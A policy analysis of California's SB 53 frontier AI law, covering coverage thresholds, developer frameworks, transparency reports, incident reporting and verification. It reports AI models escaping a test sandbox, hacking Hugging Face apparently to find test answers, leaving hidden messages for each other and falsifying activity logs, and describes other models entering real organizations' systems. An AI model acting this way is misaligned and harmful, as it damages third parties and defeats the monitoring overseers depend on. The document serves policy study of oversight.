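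SB 53 lets the department review the thresholds and recommend changes, but only a new law can change them, and it would ordinarily take effect in January 2028 at the earliest. The European Commission can amend its thresholds itself. An earlier version of SB 53 gave the Attorney General a similar power to adjust coverage, but legislators removed it. LawAI had predicted that updating mechanisms would probably be cut from California's AI bills unless somebody championed them.

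In the introduction to the Carnegie report, Singer and colleagues recommend no particular threshold. Newsom also did not include the thresholds when he ordered a review of the state's AI safety laws in September 2026. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) asked for advice on at least four changes, including placing independent verification organizations inside the labs of "all large frontier developers" and requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models. Both changes would rely on the existing definitions.

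The recommendations that followed in November may go further. The Governor of California announced that the state should set baseline standards for "all AI companies", an undefined phrase that, taken literally, would include thousands of firms that meet neither test. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026). Legislators may therefore be attaching heavier duties to these definitions just as the department's first advice on them arrives. Covering too many companies would then be a more serious problem, because a needless transparency report costs a startup little, but a needless kill switch with continuous outside verification could be very expensive.

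## What developers must disclose, and in how much detail

A company that meets both tests must publish a frontier AI framework and, with each new model, a transparency report. The main rules for both are in section 22757.12 of California's Business and Professions Code, which lets the developer decide how much to write.

### What goes into a framework

The framework has to describe how the developer approaches ten subjects:

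1. building national standards, international standards and industry best practice into the framework;
2. setting thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and testing models against them;
3. taking precautions that depend on the test results;
4. reviewing the tests and precautions before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house;
5. using third parties to assess the risks and the precautions;
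6. updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs a new transparency report;
7. protecting the weights, or parameters, of unreleased models from theft and tampering;
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. organizing the company so that staff carry all of this out;
10. managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

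Describing an "approach" requires little of a developer. On the fifth subject, a developer could arguably meet the requirement by writing that it hires outside testers whenever it thinks they would help. SB 53 makes up for this in part by requiring the developer to comply with its own framework, so the company in effect writes rules that the state can then enforce against it. The amount of detail in the framework therefore determines how much the state can enforce, as well as how much the public learns.

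### What goes into a transparency report

Every frontier developer's report must include the company's website, a way to contact the company, the model's release date, the languages it supports, its types of output (such as text or images), its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. This information could fit on one page, and little of it concerns danger.

A large developer must also summarize its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It can put all this in a system card, the technical document that leading companies already publish with new models. SB 53 encourages but doesn't require these reports to match or exceed industry best practice. One company might publish forty pages of test results, while another publishes a paragraph saying it tested for biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks and found them acceptable. A court might find the paragraph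 too thin, but the statute has few standards for deciding how much detail is enough.

The report is due when a company deploys a new or "substantially modified" model. In AGORA's copy of the act, deploying a model means making it available to a third party, unless the main purpose is development or evaluation. The company decides what counts as a substantial modification, using criteria set out in its own framework. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), for example, a later version of a model gets a new full assessment only if its abilities have materially improved and the improvement could undermine the company's reasons for accepting the risk. This rule is sensible, but the company itself judges whether both conditions are met.

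### Redactions and misleading statements

A developer may redact these documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It doesn't need prior approval, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing what the redaction protects. A company might explain that it cut two pages on testing whether its model could help someone work with pathogens, because they could assist an attacker. A company that never wrote those pages would owe no explanation, so the rule slightly favors vague drafting.

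Some companies set their own redaction rules for documents they publish voluntarily. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lets the company withhold any confidential business information from its risk reports, a broader exception than SB 53's for trade secrets. But it also provides for outside reviewers to read a nearly complete version and comment publicly on the redactions. The policy requires this review when a report on a model that could automate AI research omits so much that readers couldn't judge its conclusions.

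The ban on false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk is worded broadly enough to cover a blog post or a chief executive's interview, as well as the required documents. A developer has a defense only if its statement was reasonable at the time and made in good faith. If a company tests a model competently and reports that the model can't help anyone build a biological weapon, it has probably not broken the law even if the report turns out to be wrong. But if the company ran four tests and published only the three with reassuring results, its statement could be misleading even though every word was true.

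The ban is most useful against specific claims, such as "the model failed all 40 tasks," which are either true or false. A vague claim like "we take robust precautions" is almost impossible to disprove, even with full access to the company's records.

### A vague promise and a precise one

The legislature called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" in its findings, but the disclosure rules set no common format. Singer and colleagues treat the level of detail as a choice for California, but developers currently decide how much detail to give.

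Consider a promise to test models for hacking ability before staff use them. These two versions are invented. The vague one reads:

> We assess our most capable models for cyber risks at appropriate points in development and apply precautions proportionate to the risk.

The precise one reads:

> Before more than 50 employees can use a new model, staff who did not train it will give it our 40 hacking tasks, with ten attempts at each. If it completes 12 or more without help, only the security team may use it until the board's safety committee gives written approval for wider use.

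Suppose 300 engineers use a new model for a month before anyone tests it, and it then completes 20 of the tasks. The company broke the precise promise as soon as more than 50 employees had used the model. Under the vague promise, it can say that a month in was an appropriate point to test and that its ordinary monitoring was a proportionate precaution. Readers of the precise version also learn who runs the tests and what result would make the company change course.

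Precise commitments have drawbacks, though. Models may soon complete all 40 tasks, and the test would then no longer distinguish a dangerous model from a very dangerous one. Attackers may also succeed with 500 attempts where ten would fail. In either case, the company could keep its promise without protecting anyone. A precise trigger can also be set too high, and one that required all 40 tasks would be nearly worthless. Because breaking the promise would break the law, the company's lawyers might suggest raising the trigger from 12 tasks to 35 or leaving the board out of the promise.

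Anthropic's record shows how hard it is to keep a firm promise. Its 2023 policy, which Zhu quotes, committed the company to pause training or delay releases if its safety measures fell behind its models. The 2024 version allowed interim safety measures instead, and the February 2026 version dropped the unilateral commitment to pause. Anthropic says the world may end up less safe if one developer stops while less careful ones carry on. It kept a narrower promise to delay a highly capable model while it has a clear lead over competitors. These policies were voluntary, and Anthropic's argument is about competition, not legal liability, but a legal duty to keep promises gives companies another reason to make fewer of them.

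The best compromise is probably for a framework to set who runs the tests, which steps must wait for the results, who decides and what happens if the model fails. Those rules needn't change every few months. The tasks and passing scores could go in a dated annex or in each transparency report, where the company could update them and explain why. SB 53 already allows this, although it doesn't require it.

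### Two published frameworks on the same point

Both Anthropic and Google DeepMind have a threshold for AI that can do AI research. Anthropic handles its SB 53 duties in a compliance framework separate from its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, but in July 2026 it aligned the framework's threshold for automated research with the policy's, according to the framework's changelog, which Zhu reproduces.

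| | Anthropic, July 2026 | Google DeepMind, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Automation | Its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers, at no more than five times the cost | A model can do all the work of any Google research team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost |
| Acceleration | AI capabilities are advancing at twice the baseline rate, or the company expects them to, and automated research plausibly explains much of the increase | The company has used the model to speed up AI development, and progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates" |
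| Baseline | Both the rate it would expect and the fastest it has seen over at least three model generations, without significant help from AI | "Historical rates", with no period given |
| Planned response | Ambitious security research, logs of all critical development work, systematic tests of the model's behavior, and risk reports with outside review | A recommended security level, and a written safety case that the company must accept before release or high-risk internal use |

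Anthropic gives a worked example of "twice the rate". Suppose that in a normal year a company's computing power triples and the company uses it three times as efficiently, for an effective increase of 3 × 3 = 9 times. Twice the rate would mean two years of progress in one, an increase of 9 × 9 = 81 times, not 18.

Someone with access to Anthropic's records could apply its definition and reach an answer. Under Google DeepMind's definition, two honest reviewers could disagree about whether a 40% increase in the pace of research was "substantial". Anthropic's definition still leaves room for judgment, because researchers have no agreed measure of overall AI capability and "plausibly" is open to interpretation.

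Anthropic is much less precise about what it must do once a model crosses the threshold. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company then commits to pursue the relevant goals in its public safety roadmap, but the policy describes those goals as "not hard commitments". Google DeepMind also leaves itself discretion, since it can accept weaker security than it recommends if it judges that security adequate. The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticizes the company's reliance on internal judgment and calls the framework's new one-paragraph governance section thin.

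Anthropic has also had to revise the precise threshold in its compliance framework, on 8 June 2026 and again on 24 July. This supports the objection that precise rules go out of date. It also shows that a company can update one within weeks, so the problem seems tolerable as long as readers can see what changed.

### Changes that readers miss

Google DeepMind's threshold used to be more precise. An earlier version referred to AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates" and covered a model that could be used for this, even if nobody had done so. In September 2025 the company revised its definitions, which it said it had "sharpened" (Google DeepMind, 2025). The revision removed the figure, the dates and the wording that covered models not yet used this way.

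SB 53 now requires large developers to publish and justify material changes to their frameworks. In *Anthropic's Plan to Comply With State AI Law*, Wu (2025) quoted a claim from a company blog post that under the law, transparency commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". Zhu's study of framework revisions is the best evidence on whether that is true.

Zhu, of the Oxford Internet Institute, collected 43 versions of 12 developers' frameworks and compared 12 pairs of consecutive versions from the seven developers that had more than one. He counted a change as material if it altered a commitment's scope, its trigger, who had to act, how binding it was, what the company would disclose or what would follow from a result. He then asked whether someone who read only the company's account of the revision would know that the commitment had changed, and in which direction.

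Four of the pairs, all from Elon Musk's company xAI, had no account of the changes. The other eight pairs contained 392 material changes. In their accounts, the companies identified 140 of these, mentioned another 134 only vaguely and omitted 118. The strict rate of 64% counts both the vaguely mentioned and the omitted changes, while the lenient rate of 30% counts only the omitted ones. The strict rate ranged from 48% for Google DeepMind's latest revision to 86% for Microsoft's.

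Microsoft had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months, but changed this to at least every twelve. Its changelog vaguely described the change as "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". The entry gives a reason, as SB 53 requires, but readers can't tell from it that the discussions may now be half as frequent. SB 53 requires a review only once a year, so a legal minimum may have replaced a stricter voluntary promise.

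Some of the study's results are less damning than they first appear. Three quarters of the 306 changes to existing commitments were weakenings or removals, but the companies also added 173 new commitments. If those count as improvements, slightly under half of all the changes made a framework weaker. In their accounts of the changes, companies failed to identify 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings under the strict standard, but 33% and 30% under the lenient one. They therefore tended to mention weakenings vaguely rather than omit them. The 64% figure also excludes five Anthropic revisions that came with a redline, a marked-up copy showing every edit.

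The coding is another weakness. Anthropic's Claude models assisted with the first pass and did all the independent checks, although Anthropic was one of the companies under study. When two other Claude models recoded a sample of 50 commitments, they got strict rates of 52% and 55%, compared with Zhu's 58% for the same sample. An error of that size would not change the main finding.

The law has not visibly improved matters. The strict rate was 60% for revisions before SB 53 took effect and 67% for those after it, but one group had only three revisions and the other five, so the difference means little. Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change and its direction. This seems clearly worth doing, since a company knows what it has changed and software can produce a redline in seconds. In the one redlined revision that Zhu traced in full, the redline showed all five material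 changes, while the company's written summaries left two unclear.

California could also require companies to keep old versions of their compliance frameworks online. Anthropic's framework has a changelog covering four versions, but the company has removed the first three from the site that hosts the framework, so readers can't check the changelog against the texts.

### Models that stay inside the company

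Transparency reports don't cover models that a company has not released. For these, SB 53 relies on the framework's section on internal use and on the summaries that large developers send to Cal OES, normally every three months. Developers must summarize "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, but the law doesn't specify how often they must assess this risk or what a summary should contain.

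Few people will read the summaries. The act limits access to them within Cal OES and exempts them from public records requests. The clause that lets the state pass incident reports to the legislature and others doesn't mention the summaries, and neither does the clause on the agency's yearly report. Legislators might therefore never learn whether a series of summaries is reassuring or alarming, even though the law is meant to produce evidence for them.

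*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, by Jacob Charnock and three co-authors at MATS Research, suggests what the summaries could contain. It focuses on models that do sensitive work inside a company, such as AI research, writing training data or testing other models. Some of these models may also be available to the public. The paper divides its proposals into four groups and, for each group, gives an objection that companies might raise.

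| Subject | Examples of proposed disclosures | Possible objection |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Scores on tests of AI research skill; how far internal models are ahead of public ones; their share of the computing power that the company spends on running models in-house | Reveals strategy and may push rivals to go faster |
| Usage | The tasks models do; whether they run for seconds or days without human direction; the share of changes to the training process that an expert reviews | Reveals working methods and invites scrutiny |
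| Safety measures | Monitoring and other controls; attempts to defeat them; tests for deceptive behavior | Helps attackers find weaknesses |
| Governance | Forbidden uses; who has access; how the company responds to worrying behavior | Discourages companies from looking closely at their own practices |

Charnock and colleagues would handle most of these objections by publishing a general summary and giving the details to regulators or trusted evaluators in confidence. They propose a report every 90 days, or sooner if the company's use of internal models changes significantly. They admit they did not estimate how much staff time and money this would take.

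If companies won't disclose everything, the paper prioritizes four items: which behaviors the company monitors and how it would respond, how internal models differ from public ones, what safety measures are in place, and how much of the training process human experts review. These choices are a reasonable way to limit the burden on companies. But the list omits how long models work unsupervised and what share of computing power they use, which would be among the best signs that AI was taking over the research.

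### Recursive self-improvement

Singer and colleagues want California to prepare for recursive self-improvement, which begins when AI fully automates AI research. An "intelligence explosion" might follow, in which each generation of AI would build a more capable successor, possibly more quickly each time.

Automated AI research deserves separate treatment because, as Anthropic warns in its policy, it alone could speed up progress so much that all the other threats the policy lists develop very quickly. Anthropic also warns that AI systems may by then be doing much of the research behind its risk assessments, and may be able to manipulate the evidence. A disclosure could then be unreliable even if everyone who signed it was honest.

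A report that comes out with a model could easily miss all this. Suppose a company needs 12 weeks to build a model that can do AI research, and each new model halves the time needed for the next. The second model takes six weeks, the third three and the fourth a week and a half:

12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 = 22.5 weeks

If the company releases none of these models, it owes no transparency report. With summaries due every 13 weeks, Cal OES would hear about the first model in week 13 and nothing more until week 26. By then, the company would have had the fourth model for more than three weeks. The halving is only an assumption, and shortages of computing power or slow experiments could prevent it. But a fixed schedule works worst when the state would most need to know. Requiring a report whenever a company crosses a stated threshold, in addition to the regular summaries, would work better.

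The definition of catastrophic risk leaves another gap because the law's list of dangers does not include faster research. A company could assess the listed dangers, find them low and send Cal OES a summary without mentioning that AI was doing most of its research.

Some developers have promised more than the law requires. Anthropic says it will publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than any model it has publicly analyzed. This commitment covers risks from automated research and from models acting against the company's intentions. Anthropic's risk reports, due every three to six months, must cover any internal model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Google DeepMind says only that it aims to share relevant information with the authorities if a model reaches a critical capability level and poses an unmitigated,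 material risk to public safety.

Companies' disclosures about how much of their research AI does are hard to compare. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic reported in 2026 that its staff were on average four times as productive with Mythos Preview, a model it used widely in-house before release. That figure predates the company's newer models and measures people's output, not the pace of AI progress. Anthropic warns in its own policy that doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double progress. OpenAI disclosed that its researchers used Codex, its coding agent, to monitor and debug the training of new versions of Codex. This is an example of AI helping to build its successor, but it doesn't show how much the AI helped. Under its framework, Google DeepMind may use information about its own success in speeding up research to judge whether a model has reached its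 thresholds, so it has a reason to track this internally.

SB 53 doesn't require developers to publish a common measure. A good one to start with would be the share of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews, because developers could report it without revealing the changes, and a steep fall would be easy to notice.

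## What counts as a critical safety incident

Companies describe how they plan to prevent disasters in frameworks and transparency reports, but the state learns mainly from incident reports when prevention has failed or nearly failed. SB 53 requires an incident report only for a "critical safety incident", and the state interpreted that term as not covering one of the first known cases of AI models attacking another company on their own.

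### Four clauses

The definition that the California Legislature enacted has four clauses, and an event has to meet only one of them.

| What happens | Harm needed before a report is due |
|---|---|
| Someone accesses, alters or copies a frontier model's weights without permission | Death or bodily injury |
| A catastrophic risk comes true | Harm, probably on the scale of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage |
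| A frontier model gets out of control | Death or bodily injury |
| A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring | None, but the behavior must show materially increased catastrophic risk and must happen outside a test designed to bring it out |

An earlier version of the bill covered more incidents. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said that one change, meant to address opponents' concerns, limited some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm".

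That change has odd results. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of a lab's best unreleased model, the lab would not have to report the theft until it led to an injury. But if a model steering a warehouse robot ignored a command to stop and the robot broke a worker's finger, the lab would probably have to report it, because the law sets no minimum severity for a bodily injury.

Misuse is harder to fit into the definition. Suppose a terrorist uses a model's advice to make a poison that kills 12 people. Nobody has stolen the weights, the model has done what its user asked, and the death toll is far below 50. A court might decide that a catastrophic risk had partly come true, but the more natural reading is that the developer has no duty to report the attack.

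Only the deception clause can give the state a warning before anyone is hurt. It applies when a model deceives its developer, not a customer, and only "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". If testers give a model a chance to hide something from its monitors, to see whether it will, and it does, the company doesn't have to report it. The exclusion doesn't apply if the same model hides the same thing while doing routine programming for staff.

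The exclusion is sensible, since companies might run fewer of these tests if they had to report each success to the state. The requirement of "materially increased" risk is more problematic. The law gives no baseline for measuring the increase, and the company is the first to judge whether its own model's behavior was bad enough to qualify.

Some accounts of the law omit the deception clause. The California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for legislators, describes the reporting duty as covering death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage. A legislator who relied on that summary would think the law provided no early warning.

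### Filing a report

A developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it. SB 1047 would have allowed 72 hours, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. A developer must warn of an imminent danger within 24 hours, but the warning can go to the police, so Cal OES may not be the first to hear about the most urgent cases.

The law doesn't define discovery. A company might notice strange activity in its systems one month, trace it to a model the next, and establish only later that the model had deceived employees. Its lawyers would presumably count the reporting deadline from the last of these dates.

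The reporting form must cover the date of the event, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it was associated with internal use of a model. A developer that learns more afterwards "may" amend its report but doesn't have to, so a report that lists the cause as unknown can stay that way.

Public access to the Cal OES portal could be valuable because the victim of an attack by an AI system may notice it before the developer does.

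Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code exempts incident reports from public records requests (full text at Counsel Stack). The state may also redact reports before passing them on to legislators or the governor (CalMatters, 2025).

The agency's anonymized yearly report must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Few companies train frontier models, so if only two or three incidents qualify in a year, the agency may struggle to say anything useful without revealing which companies were involved.

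### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing internally how well its models could hack, and had reduced or switched off their usual safety restrictions to get a true measurement. Two models, one of them unreleased, got out of the isolated test environment and onto the internet. They then broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, apparently to look for the answers to the test. The Assembly's background paper cites a count of 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July.

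KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without help from OpenAI, which took several more days to connect the attack with its own testing. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI acknowledged on 21 July that its models were responsible. OpenAI also informed the European Union's AI Office, as LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes.

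At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. An agency spokesperson later told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is a fair description of the law's purpose, since a theft of OpenAI's payroll records, for instance, would be an ordinary crime that happened to affect an AI company. But it is a less convincing reason not to require a report when the company's own models carried out the hack.

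Snow's conclusion is clearly right for the clauses that require harm. No one reported an injury, and nothing suggests damage anywhere near $1 billion. The deception clause is harder to judge. SB 53 excludes tests designed to bring out deception of the developer, but OpenAI's test was designed to bring out hacking. The exclusion is therefore narrower than KQED described when it wrote that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

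There is also evidence of deception. OpenAI let two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate. Mission Local reports that they found the agents had left secret messages for one another and falsified parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board, and 700 joined the attack. Falsifying logs looks very much like using a deceptive technique to subvert the developer's monitoring.

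It is debatable whether this showed *materially increased catastrophic risk*. The damage was a tiny fraction of $1 billion. But an unsupervised cyberattack is one of the dangers on SB 53's list, and models that can carry one out together and falsify the record are surely closer to a catastrophic attack than models that can't. I don't expect every court to agree, but the argument for a report seems at least as strong as the argument against one. Snow did not have the outside report when he testified, because it appeared in late August. Cal OES had good reason to reconsider the question once it was out.

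The deadline would also have been uncertain. OpenAI went public eight days after the attack ended, well within 15 days, but it has acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. If that activity was already a critical safety incident and noticing it counted as discovery, the deadline passed by mid-June, weeks before the models reached Hugging Face.

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, told Mission Local he believed the earlier bill would have covered the incident. He told KQED that SB 53 was "meaningful and impactful" but that the work was unfinished. Tara Gallegos, a spokesperson for the governor's office, also defended SB 53, saying it was "designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

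Gallegos's defense is stronger for other parts of the law, because the yearly review of definitions doesn't cover the term "critical safety incident." Legislators can still amend that definition. Kuang (2026) also reported, in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, that Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new AI safety rules that September.

OpenAI has proposed its own wording, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). The company wants developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. This would cover the Hugging Face attack, and the word "could" means nobody has to prove a loss. But it would miss a model that deceived its own developer without touching anyone else's systems, and it might miss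 an attack that knocked a hospital's computers offline without exposing patient records.

OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, so its change of position attracted suspicion. An expert interviewed for *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) suggested that stricter rules might hold back competitors that could not afford the safeguards. OpenAI says its own new security measures brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". The suspicion is reasonable for security mandates but weaker for a duty to report, which costs little unless a company has many incidents to report.

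### What Anthropic found in its logs

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check 141,000 logs of its own tests. Kyla Guru, a policy manager at the company, described the results at the August hearing (transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026). In three cases, a test environment had an internet connection it should not have had, and Claude models got into real organizations' systems. Guru said the models believed they were still in the exercise and that no customer data was affected. Anthropic stopped the testing, told the organizations and asked an outside group to review what had happened.

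The two companies' cases look alike to the victims but differ under the deception clause. OpenAI's models escaped a closed environment and falsified records. Anthropic's models used access that people had left open and, according to Guru, hid nothing from the company. If that account is accurate, none of SB 53's four clauses applies to Anthropic's case, even though its models broke into three organizations when the company was supposed to be containing them.

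Guru also gave an example with human attackers. In September 2025, Anthropic investigated a Chinese state-sponsored group that had used its model to spy on 30 organizations, with the AI doing 80–90% of the work. SB 53 was not yet in force, but even today Anthropic would probably not have to report the same campaign. Nobody stole the model's weights or was injured, and the attackers kept control of the model.

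Anthropic's review also shows how one company's disclosure can help others. Anthropic found its three incidents because OpenAI had publicly described a similar one. A confidential report to Cal OES might not have had the same effect, because SB 53 doesn't require the agency to warn other developers. An anonymized summary the following year would have come too late to be much use. So California should give Cal OES a quick way to tell developers what kind of failure to look for, even if the state also widens the definition.

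### Sorting the reports

A wider definition would bring in more reports, and Cal OES would have to decide which to deal with first. Singer and colleagues list this triage among California's early design choices. It is difficult because serious incidents are rare, so even a good screening method produces mostly false alarms.

Here is an illustrative case. In one year Cal OES receives 200 reports, of which 4 are serious. A quick screen catches 90% of the serious ones and wrongly flags 10% of the rest:

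- serious reports flagged: 4 × 0.9 = 3.6
- other reports flagged: 196 × 0.1 = 19.6
- total flagged: 3.6 + 19.6 = 23.2

About 23 reports get a closer look, and fewer than 4 of them are serious. That is roughly one in six, even though the screen is right nine times out of ten. If a full examination takes three working days, the screen reduces the work from 600 days to about 70, but it misses a serious incident every two or three years.

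If a narrow definition reduced the total to 20 reports and covered only one of the 4 serious incidents, the same screen would flag an average of 0.9 serious reports and 1.9 others. About a third of the 2.8 flagged reports would therefore be serious. The agency's staff would waste less time, so the system would look better to them, even though three serious incidents were never reported to the agency.

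On these figures, the broad definition catches 2.7 more serious incidents a year and requires about 61 more days of work, or a quarter of one employee's year. That is well worth the extra work if a serious incident is anything like the attack on Hugging Face. The numbers are invented, but the broad definition would still be worthwhile if each examination took five times as long.

The definition can also be too broad. If there were 20,000 reports and still only 4 serious incidents, the screen would flag about 2,000 reports, and examining them would take about 25 people working full-time. A duty to report "any unexpected behavior" could easily produce that many reports, because AI models often behave unexpectedly. A short list of specific events would be safer. It might include unauthorized entry into another organization's systems, theft of model weights, and tampering with the developer's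 logs, whether or not anyone was hurt.

A flood of reports is more likely to come from the public than from developers, since anyone can use the portal and few people know what the statute means by a critical safety incident. SB 53 already lets Cal OES cope with this by making its review of public reports optional. But the agency should be careful about ignoring them, because Hugging Face would have counted as a member of the public in July, and it knew about the attack before OpenAI did.

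How well a screen works also depends on the information it uses. None of the four items on the mandatory form covers whether the model is still running, whether it still has access to someone's systems, or whether other companies use the same setup. These facts matter more for judging urgency than the reasons an event meets a legal definition. The law sets out what the reporting mechanism must include but does not appear to stop Cal OES from asking for more.

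Companies might object that a wider reporting duty penalizes the developers that look hardest for incidents. A lab that checks 141,000 logs will find more incidents than one that checks none, so it may look more dangerous. Public incident counts do have this problem. Confidential reports reduce it. A rule that developers must actively look for listed events would also reduce it, and OpenAI proposed something close to this.

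### What happens to the evidence

An incident report starts with the company's own version of events. Anyone checking it needs the underlying records and the authority to examine them. LaRoche (2026) argues in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, published in the online journal Lawfare, that state laws provide for neither. California, New York and Illinois all require frontier developers to report certain incidents, but their laws do not specify what evidence a developer must keep or what investigation should follow.

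The text of SB 53 confirms this for California. The law requires developers to keep the original text of redacted passages for five years, but its incident section doesn't require them to keep the logs of a model's actions, the instructions it received or the version of the model involved. Cal OES must "review" the developer's report, but the section gives it no power to demand records or interview staff.

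As the Hugging Face case shows, an outside investigation can give the public much more information than a four-item form, but it may still be incomplete. METR and Redwood Research could investigate because OpenAI allowed them to, and OpenAI chose the dates they examined. Mission Local reports that these covered only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had seen irregular activity in May. At the company's request, the investigators also agreed not to assess how effective its safeguards were or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem, which were the questions most likely to embarrass it.

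California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has since announced his own investigation, which could go further. LawAI wants investigative powers in place beforehand and calls for mandatory incident reporting "with the ability to investigate serious incidents".

Preserving evidence is particularly important with AI because so much of it is easy to lose. A company may retrain or delete an unreleased model within weeks, and staff may routinely delete test logs to save space. If models have falsified some of the logs, investigators will need copies that the models could not reach. *Investigation of large language models, GenAI, and proprietary AI systems* (Scanlon, 2026) uses the term "forensic readiness" for preparing AI systems so that investigators can examine them later, which includes preserving digital evidence. Anthropic's review is a good argument for this preparation, because the company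 could find three old incidents only because it still had the logs.

Aviation has dealt with these problems for decades. An American aircraft operator must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board of any accident, and of certain serious incidents, such as a fire in flight or a failure of the flight controls, even if no one is hurt. The operator must preserve the wreckage, recordings and records until the board takes them or releases them. The board then runs its own investigation and publishes the findings. Pilots and controllers can report lesser mistakes confidentially to a separate system run by NASA.

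Federal cybersecurity law follows a similar pattern. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 provides for companies in essential industries to report major cyber incidents within 72 hours and preserve the relevant data, under rules that a federal agency has to write. California's data-breach law, which KQED contrasts with the lack of any such public duty for AI developers, is less helpful as a model because it puts the duty on the company that lost people's data, which in July could only have been Hugging Face, the victim.

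The comparison with aviation is imperfect. Aviation investigators have studied thousands of crashes and know which failures tend to come before them, so they can list the near misses worth reporting with some confidence. Nobody can do that yet for frontier AI, and some items on any list will turn out to be harmless. That seems a better reason to revise the list often than to wait for injuries. Farella Braun + Martel's *California’s New Roadmap for Frontier AI Policy* describes the California working group's June 2025 suggestion of a public registry of AI incidents, similar to those for aviation and pharmaceuticals. SB 53 has a confidential portal instead.

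A duty to preserve evidence would be the least burdensome of these changes. A developer that suspects a listed event has happened would have to keep the logs, the instructions and the exact version of the model for a fixed period, with a copy stored where the model can't access it. The duty should apply even when the developer decides the event is not reportable. Otherwise a developer that decides wrongly could lawfully delete the only records that would prove the mistake.

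## What it takes to verify a developer's claim

Frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports all start as a company's account of itself. Singer and colleagues want California to develop "a robust verification ecosystem" to check these accounts. They don't define the term in their introduction, but it seems to cover government checks on companies' claims and a stronger "evaluation and assessment ecosystem", which presumably means the people and organizations that test models. They also expect many governments to want confidence that a model has gone through suitable safety tests before allowing its release.

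Verifying a developer's claim can mean confirming that a required document exists and is complete, that the company did what the document says, that its test results are accurate, or that those results show the risk is low. A company could therefore truthfully announce that an outsider had verified its report when the outsider had only checked that no section was missing.

### Four claims, four kinds of evidence

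| Claim | Evidence a checker needs | Access a checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| The document exists and is complete | The published text and the list of required contents | The company's website, plus the full text of any redacted passages |
| The company did what the document says | Dated logs of who used the model, records of decisions, interviews | Internal records and staff |
| The test results are accurate | The tasks, the settings, full transcripts and ideally a fresh run | The model itself, with its safety restrictions switched off where the test requires that |
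| The conclusion that risk is low follows | The whole argument, evidence about safeguards, and anything that points the other way | All of the above, and enough expertise to notice what the company overlooked |

The invented promise about hacking tests shows how these claims differ. The company promises to give each new model ten attempts at each of 40 hacking tasks before more than 50 employees can use it, and to restrict the model if it completes 12 or more tasks. Suppose the company reports that a new model completed 9 tasks and that the risk of a catastrophic cyberattack is therefore low.

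Anyone could confirm in an afternoon that the framework covers all ten subjects and that the transparency report includes all the required summaries. But the access logs show that 180 employees were using the model nine days before the test, so the company broke its promise, and nothing it published would reveal this.

Now suppose the logs show no irregularities and the testers followed every step. An outsider reruns the test and gets 14 instead of 9, which puts the score above the trigger. The original software had stopped the model after 20 minutes per attempt and recorded five unfinished tasks as failures, so the reported score was wrong even though nobody lied.

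Finally, suppose the rerun confirms the score of 9. Low risk still might not follow. Take a task that the model completes in only 1% of attempts:

- chance of at least one success in 10 attempts: 1 − 0.99^10 ≈ 10%
- chance of at least one success in 500 attempts: 1 − 0.99^500 ≈ 99%

The company would probably record that task as beyond the model's ability, but an attacker who could make 500 attempts would almost certainly complete it.

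A claim can also fail an early check and still be true. A company might skip its own tests and be right, by luck, that its model is harmless, but outsiders would have no good reason to believe the claim.

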